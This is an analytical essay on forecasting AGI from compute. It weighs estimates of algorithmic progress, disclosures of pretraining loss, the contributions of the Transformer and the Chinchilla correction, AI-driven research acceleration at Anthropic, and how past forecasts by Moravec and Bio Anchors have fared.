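A developer who wants to match an existing model has several advantages over the one who built it. The follower knows the goal is achievable, may know some of the methods, and can train on the original model's answers. Training on those answers, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and a competitor uses that model's answers to train an equally capable one with 10²⁴. The compute needed for that level of capability has fallen a hundredfold, but the competitor couldn't have done it without the first model. The saving also doesn't show that anyone can now build a model a hundred times better than 10²⁶ FLOP used to produce.

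Forecasters therefore need to distinguish catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms would bring to the best models if compute stayed the same. In the condition C(t) × A(t) ≥ R, A should measure frontier progress, because no existing model has reached the target.

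The fastest catch-up rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an independent index of capability for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on the index, the author drew a line through the models that successively lowered the compute needed to reach it. The weighted average of the slopes was a gain of about 60 times a year, and the median was 16. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20 times a year for catch-up, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

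One comparison in the analysis shows where such a large number can come from. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold gain in that time corresponds to 40-fold a year. But the newer model was set to reason at length before answering, and it cost more to run because it produced far more text. The saving in training compute therefore came partly from using more compute each time the model answered.

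Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the benchmark study with Ho and colleagues, objected that a few inefficient models drove the result. He named Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers, he said, were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor algorithms. Any competent competitor could then match them with much less compute, and the difference would look like rapid algorithmic progress. Grok 3 is a clear example. It was the first model in the data to reach one of the higher scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less estimated compute. A week is too short for algorithmic progress to explain that difference.

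The MIRI author then repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold (the unrounded figure) to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his specific claim was wrong, but thought a fall of this size after removing two models was still significant. His better objection was about the spread of the results. The measured annual gain was about twofold at one capability level and about 30,000-fold at another, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to a few models and to errors in their estimated compute. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix to their own paper and considered it unreliable. Their results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about ten.

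Shah also doubted that all of the measured gain was algorithmic progress, because developers of later models were more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, some test questions may have leaked into the training data, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Still, he agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Their forecasts were close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The MIRI author expected some model to match its score a year later with a twentieth of that compute, and Shah expected about a thirteenth. They disagreed mostly about how much of such a drop counts as algorithmic progress.

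A more recent comparison avoids some of these problems by testing models before post-training. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reported that the company, which builds coding models, had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $500,000. Magic measured how well the models predicted text that it had kept out of training. The compute saving relative to DeepSeek's model was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Relative to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was 47-fold on code but only 15-fold on mathematics. The efficiency ratio between two fixed training recipes therefore varies by subject, and an average over benchmarks depends on which subjects they cover. Magic couldn't make the same comparison with Claude or GPT, whose base models aren't public,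 so some of its advantage may come from methods that larger companies already use.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Outside researchers have to guess how much compute went into most leading models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), giving these researchers a different kind of evidence. Pachocki argued that this loss is the key measure of progress because most techniques in modern AI draw on the intelligence a model acquires by learning to predict a very large body of data.

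A model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

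The improvement was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was larger.

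Some of the flat stretch may be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so a better model could have the same loss per token as a worse one. Mowshowitz mentions this possibility. He also mentions Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, but doubts it. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of text from its own codebase.

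Even if the curve is accurate, a forecaster can't use it to work out how much of the improvement came from algorithms. OpenAI plotted loss against time, rather than against training FLOP as Raschka would have liked, so the sharp fall in 2026 could reflect larger training runs, better methods, better data or any mixture of them.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). The paper includes the company's loss curve but warns that loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902 but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss,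 0.876, but scored 137, well below o3.

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large enough to affect any estimate of the algorithmic share. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51. With their average k, achieving that improvement through training compute alone would have required about 80 times as much. With the k of individual LLaMA families, the figure ranges from 40 to almost 500. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. That training also used compute, and o3 uses more compute than GPT-4o when it answers, so algorithms don't account for the full factor of 80. But a study based on pretraining loss would have found almost no progress between the two models.

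Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used under 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

If frontier training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, a leading model in 2026 would have used about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of Anthropic's best models used less than a sixth of that amount, so someone who assumed that capability follows training compute would have expected them to trail the frontier.

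Kaplan's figures also affect the earlier estimates, which rely on outsiders' guesses about compute. Suppose researchers overestimated the compute of the latest models by a factor of three but were right about models from two years before. Then the true annual gain in efficiency would be √3, or about 1.7, times what they calculated, and a measured sixfold gain would be about tenfold. If they overestimated both by the same factor, the rate wouldn't change.

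Anthropic's figure supports only limited conclusions about the field as a whole. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports the company's clarification that the figure includes post-training, which rules out the simplest explanation for the low number. But Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, including Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on similar remarks by co-founder Sam McCandlish. If so, part of the difference between Claude and the expected trend reflects Anthropic's lead over its competitors rather than the whole field's rate of improvement.

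### Calculating the share

Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply each other, so their contributions add up only in logarithms. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, the share of growth that comes from algorithms is

log a / (log a + log c)

Compute growth of 3.6-fold a year contributes 0.56 orders of magnitude annually. Threefold algorithmic progress contributes 0.48, or 46% of the combined growth, and sixfold progress contributes 0.78, or 58%. The table also shows how long it would take to close the gap of twelve orders of magnitude from the earlier example.

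| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Annual gain | Algorithmic share | Years to gain twelve orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 46% | 11.6 |
| Most capable models, Ho and colleagues | 6× | 58% | 9.0 |
| Most efficient models, Ho and colleagues | 9× | 63% | 7.9 |
| Catch-up, median, MIRI | 16× | 68% | 6.8 |
| Catch-up, weighted average, MIRI | 60× | 76% | 5.1 |

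Algorithms account for more than half of the growth whenever they improve faster than compute, which here means more than 3.6-fold a year. The sixfold estimate therefore agrees with Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated, though Kaplan gave no percentage. But that estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter. Ho and colleagues obtained factors of 1 to 50 a year across the three families, which correspond to shares from zero to 75%. Cotra assumed that efficiency doubles every two to three years, which implies a share of only 15% to 21% at the same growth in compute, well below all the central estimates in the table.

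The last two rows show the effect of mistakenly using a catch-up rate for the frontier. The share rises by only 18 percentage points between sixfold and sixtyfold progress, but the wait falls from nine years to five. The share is therefore a poor test of whether two forecasters agree, because both could say that algorithms provide roughly two-thirds of progress and still expect AGI several years apart.

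Another difficulty is deciding what to count as an algorithm. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of training recipe (network design and training method) and public dataset from different years between 2019 and 2025. The earliest dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the latest came from a far larger collection, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will make a model better. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it only 3.7-fold.

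The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is lower than the other estimates for language models, perhaps because the experiment excluded post-training and used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. If their split applied to frontier models, about 30 percentage points of a 46% algorithmic share would come from data and 16 from models.

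Better data belongs in A(t), since it lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. But a forecaster who extrapolates the gains from better data assumes that developers will keep finding better text or ways to generate it. Patel and Han point out that people aren't producing another internet, and that filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far. They didn't test whether synthetic data can make up the difference.

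Compute used at run time causes a different problem, because forecasters usually leave it out of both C(t) and R. When a reasoning model does better by thinking for longer, the studies above attribute the improvement to its training algorithm. That is partly right, since an older model would gain little from the same time. But if every answer takes a hundred times as much computation, a company needs more chips to run the model, and a forecast based only on training compute will leave out those chips.

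The largest training run is also a small part of what companies spend on compute. According to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Magic paid about $4 million for a run of around 10²⁴ FLOP. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $400 million, or 4% of Anthropic's spending in that quarter. Much of the rest presumably goes on serving customers, but some pays for experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms. The calculation above attributes none of those gains to compute.

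## Whether algorithmic gains are steady and whether they depend on compute

The annual rates in the previous section are based on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training old and new kinds of language model side by side. They wanted to find out which inventions produced the threefold annual gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. That gain compounds to about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

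### Old and new networks compared

Gundlach's team ran an ablation experiment on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth the size of GPT-3. They replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. No single improvement doubled training efficiency. Moving a normalisation step to an earlier point in each layer made training 1.87 times as efficient, a newer way of encoding each word's position made it 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function 1.17 times. Changing the learning rate schedule hardly mattered.

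The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together predicts that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than the type of network it replaced, but when the researchers compared the two networks directly, the ratio was only 7.9. They compare this to cars. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing old parts in a modern car exaggerates how much each new part contributed. A forecaster who adds up published improvements overestimates total progress in the same way.

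Gundlach's team couldn't test everything, so they used other studies' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and one newer network design. With those included, the total gain at this small scale is about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 to explain.

The older network in the comparison is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, so a detail from the first sentence has to survive hundreds of updates to be useful in the last. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on every earlier token. The researchers trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers, and the Transformers' advantage grew with size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder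 one.

The reason is that, in the fitted curves, the avoidable part of a Transformer's error shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute, while an LSTM's shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.067). The Transformer's advantage therefore more than doubles each time its compute grows tenfold. This is a scale-dependent gain, meaning its benefit grows with compute. The smaller changes since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any scale, because a Transformer with its original parts had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern version's.

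Developers made a second scale-dependent gain by correcting a mistake in how they divided compute between network size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most additional compute into size. A developer who followed it with 100 times the compute would train a network 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that size and text should grow equally, by about ten times each in this example, and applied the finding to a model called Chinchilla. Kaplan's rule wastes little compute at the scales his team tested, but more and more at larger scales.

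Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. But the 2023 figures are extrapolated to nearly five orders of magnitude more compute than the experiments used. The largest Transformer tested took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. Extrapolating from small models is risky. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because his team had fitted curves to models that were too small.

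The total is also very sensitive to the slopes of the two curves. If the difference between their exponents is up to 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have spent years finding the best settings for Transformers and far less time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The finding that the two changes supply most of the gain is more secure than the total, because it holds in every version of the calculation.

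The reconstruction falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain some of the gap, as could many small improvements that the study missed. Part of the gap may also come from an inflated original estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite the economist Parker Whitfill's argument that it could be about ten times too high, because the models that used more compute also tended to use better methods.

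### Measured progress without new discoveries

Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, but its measured benefit kept growing for years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over an LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and 352-fold at 2023 levels, even for developers who followed Kaplan's flawed rule. Anyone who compared each year's best model with an LSTM would have recorded steady algorithmic progress, although much of it came from using one invention at a larger scale. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that researchers make discoveries at a steady rate.

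The measured rate also depends on which older algorithm researchers compare against. Suppose that a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, while a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which sends each token through only part of the network, is always twice as efficient as an ordinary one. Developers adopt the mixture-of-experts version in the first year and discover nothing afterwards, but their compute grows tenfold every year.

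| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency relative to an LSTM | Efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ | 100× | 2× |
| 2 | 10²¹ | 200× | 2× |
| 3 | 10²² | 400× | 2× |

Algorithms become twice as efficient every year when measured against the LSTM, but don't improve at all when measured against the ordinary Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues made the same comparison using their fitted curves and the historical growth of compute, and found annual progress of 63% against LSTMs and zero against ordinary Transformers.

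Both measurements are correct, but a forecaster has to use the one that matches the compute requirement. In the condition C(t) × A(t) ≥ R, Cotra stated R for the methods of 2020, when developers were already using Transformers. The threefold rate covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the gain from replacing LSTMs, so applying it to her requirement assumes that developers will gain as much again from a comparable change. In the table, effective compute measured in ordinary-Transformer FLOP grows tenfold a year and closes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 12 years. A forecaster who also counted the twofold yearly gain measured against LSTMs would expect it to take 9.2 years. The sixfold estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues mostly avoids this error because it compares Transformers with other Transformers.

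Because some algorithmic gains grow with scale, compute regains some of its value as a predictor. If an invention's advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows 3.6-fold a year, researchers will measure about 1.5-fold algorithmic progress a year even if no one invents anything new. That part of the progress stops when compute stops growing, and developers with small compute budgets miss most of it. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

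Researchers may also need large amounts of compute to recognise a good idea. Suppose a new method is only as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² FLOP it would be 64 times as efficient as the old one, but a laboratory that could run only the small test would probably discard it.

But nobody can predict from a graph of compute when someone will invent the next Transformer. Since the Transformer supplied 72% of the reconstructed gain over eleven years, the average annual rate mostly reflects a single invention. Extrapolating that rate means assuming that developers will make another equally valuable invention in about the same time. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth curves, although the Transformer's growing advantage shows that an invention can produce a predictable trend once people have it.

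### The acceleration of 2024

Gundlach's reconstruction stops in 2023, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. OpenAI had trained them with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

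The break in the index comes five months before the first reasoning models, which weakens the link between the two. But the exact month of the break is uncertain because few models set a new record in any one year. The rate before the break also depends on rough estimates for models from before 2023.

A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The series were the Capabilities Index, the time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code. On the first three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two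 to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine the current rate of improvement precisely.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no acceleration. This benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and the researchers suggest that developers haven't done much reinforcement learning for such conditions. They also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a real break. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Their agreement is good evidence that progress accelerated in those subjects, but much weaker evidence that it accelerated in work that is hard to check, which includes much of what AGI would have to do.

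The 2024 change involved more compute as well as a new method. Around the same time, developers began to use more compute for reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer when answering. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount many times over without increasing the total, but once the share is large, the amount can grow only about as fast as the total.

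The slowdown hadn't appeared by mid-2026. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on the Capabilities Index rose 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. One change of method seems to have moved progress from one fairly steady rate to another. Someone who extrapolated the earlier trend in 2023 would have predicted too little progress, and couldn't have known this from the trend alone.

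### When compute also drives the algorithms

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker tied algorithmic progress to compute much more directly, assuming that the compute available for experiments determines how quickly researchers find better algorithms. Researchers have to train models to test a promising idea, and may have to wait for chips.

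Their model has three steps. First, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute through a power law:

Y = k × (A × C)^γ

Here k is a constant, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. A power law means that doubling effective compute always multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Measuring growth in logarithms, so that the contributions add up, gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C)

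The second step uses Davidson's equation for research, with experimental compute E in place of research effort:

growth of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

As in Davidson's model, steady growth in the input leads to steady algorithmic progress:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

In the third step, developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, so that C and E grow at the same rate, g. Substituting this into the first step gives

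growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, because training runs grow more slowly and researchers find improvements more slowly. A forecaster could forecast from compute alone even if algorithms supplied most of the gain, since past growth in the horizon would reflect how much algorithmic progress each unit of compute growth produces.

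Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The multiplier is then 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or 0.885. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles about every seven months, which is the rate METR observed between 2019 and 2025. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes almost fourteen months to double.

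They checked the first step on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. Correcting for models that had too much or too little training data for their size raised this to 95%. The fit is good, but it covers only two families, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

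The three researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. If the earlier trend continued, a model would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, that would happen in 2033, and 80% reliability on the same tasks would come seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When the researchers let the line flatten as it does for the largest models, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

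The historical evidence for proportional growth is weaker than the equations suggest. Developers' compute, staff and budgets all grew quickly between 2019 and 2025, so we would expect steady growth in the time horizon if it depended on any of them. The growth may not have been steady, given the acceleration in 2024. If a new training method made the horizon grow faster without a matching speedup in compute growth, then the multiplier changed, and it could change again.

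In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker let human labour contribute to algorithmic progress alongside compute. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, as long as the number of staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. But in the main model, more researchers can't speed up progress without more compute, whether they are people or AI systems. The main model therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms, the improved AI does better research, and progress keeps accelerating on the same chips. Whitfill et al. acknowledge this and say that their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

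### AI as a research worker

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill also worked on, uses a model that allows for this process to examine how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be to sustain an acceleration by itself. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% while staff and chips stay fixed. Further research slows because the easiest ideas are gone, but it also speeds up because the AI doing some of it has improved. If the net effect is that researchers add improvements more than 1% faster, progress accelerates. If the increase is smaller, the rate of progress gradually falls, even though AI is still helping.

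They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and think it has been rising. In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and his co-author Tom Cunningham called these estimates very loose. They listed several things that might halt an acceleration, including shortages of data, training compute and compute for experiments, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

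Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow skills needed for AI research from broader ones. AI could become very good at making training more efficient without improving nearly as much at running a business or caring for patients. So even a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic progress might bring AGI forward by less than the research benchmarks imply.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A productivity gain much smaller than eightfold is reasonable, because writing code is only part of research.

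METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, the acceleration was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced it to 1.4-fold.

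METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If they are right, research labour matters much more than in the main model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separately judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

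Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% estimate is an informed judgement by people with unusual access, and outsiders can do little to improve on it.

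In a late-2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) proposed a different cause, pointing out that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up about twofold in 2024 and progress in Anthropic's by a similar amount in late 2025. Few people credit coding agents with the first acceleration, because agents were still poor at the time. The second might be the same improvement, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

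The public scores are consistent with this. In Epoch AI's data, the best Claude score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Over nearly the same period as that faster rise, the best score from any developer kept rising at about 15 points a year. Anthropic was catching up and then took the lead, but the frontier as a whole didn't accelerate a second time. If AI had begun to speed up research throughout the industry, we would expect some sign of it in the best score from any developer, although these figures end before the strongest models of autumn 2026.

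Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that the acceleration happened but attributes less of it to AI. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, since they have more ideas to test. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone multiplies progress by only 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. After allowing for the extra compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

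His argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because compute for experiments comes from a separate part of the budget. It is weakest where he infers how much experimental compute Anthropic added from the company's incentives. A large increase is plausible, though, because Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If he is right, compute explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than one would infer from METR's figure, but AI labour still explains a substantial part.

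On this evidence, forecasters shouldn't leave AI labour out of their models, even though nobody has shown that progress can sustain its own acceleration. We can use the appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to estimate how much including AI labour changes a forecast. The appendix gives labour a weight of 0.67 in algorithmic research and experimental compute a weight of 0.33. It counts only human staff as labour, but we can enter a faster rate for labour to represent AI's contribution.

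| Growth of compute | Growth of research labour | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 1.6× a year | 2.6× a year |
| 2× a year | 1.6× a year | 1.7× a year |
| 2× a year | 4× a year | 2.3× a year |

In this example, AI makes up for almost two-thirds of the logarithmic growth lost when compute slows. The fourfold rate is only an illustration, and the model assumes that plentiful labour can partly replace scarce experiments. If researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, extra AI labour would help less. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a shortage of compute would limit how many of them a company could run.

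## How the forecasts have fared

Anyone who forecasts AGI from compute has to estimate hardware prices, spending on hardware, algorithmic progress and how much compute AGI will require, and then work out a date. Enough time has passed to check the first three estimates against measurements. The compute requirement and the date are harder to check because nobody has built AGI yet.

### Moravec's hardware

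In *Mind Children*, Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would perform ten trillion operations a second, his estimate for the human brain, before 2010. He noted in 2004 that several supercomputers had already passed that speed, and that Virginia Tech had done so for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of Bio Anchors credited him with getting the forecast almost exactly right, but it dated the milestone to 2008, several years too late.

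Moravec also projected the same power in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Sony's PlayStation 5, which went on sale for $499 in November 2020, has a peak speed of about ten trillion floating-point operations a second. It reaches that speed only on the repetitive arithmetic of graphics, so the comparison overstates its general computing power. Even so, hardware seems to have improved faster than he projected.

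Moravec didn't predict human-level AI by 2010. He allowed ten to twenty years between cheap hardware and AI, so if the cheap hardware arrived in 2020, his reasoning implies human-level AI in the 2030s and could still turn out to be right. But he didn't account for the computation needed for training. A machine performing ten trillion operations a second would need about a thousand years to train GPT-3. Someone who owned such a machine in 2004 and knew how to design a modern language model could have run the model but not trained it.

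Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power also kept rising. In 1974 he put it at one trillion operations a second, based on a rough count of switching operations. His estimates of 1988 and 1998, based on the retina, were ten and a hundred times as high. He first thought that a project on the scale of Apollo could reach the 1974 figure in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take about twenty years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories received, but nobody funded either project.

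Moravec was right about the price of computing, but wrong in the 1970s about how much people would spend on it. He was also unsure, by at least a factor of a hundred, how much computing power AI would need. Falling prices limited the effect on his forecasts, since a tenfold increase in the computing power needed delays the predicted date by only a few years.

### Scoring Bio Anchors and Davidson's model

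In February 2026, Scott Alexander assessed both models in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's comparison of their assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about the growth of spending and the falling price of compute, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They ignored the length of training runs, which also grew. But they assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured gain was 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled annually.

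Together, their assumptions about physical compute and algorithms implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold, coincidentally the rate they had expected for the two combined, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year.

The assumed growth in physical compute is about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3). We can correct one input at a time and see how long it takes to close the gap of twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Cotra's median requirement.

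| Inputs corrected | Annual growth of effective compute | Years to gain twelve orders | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
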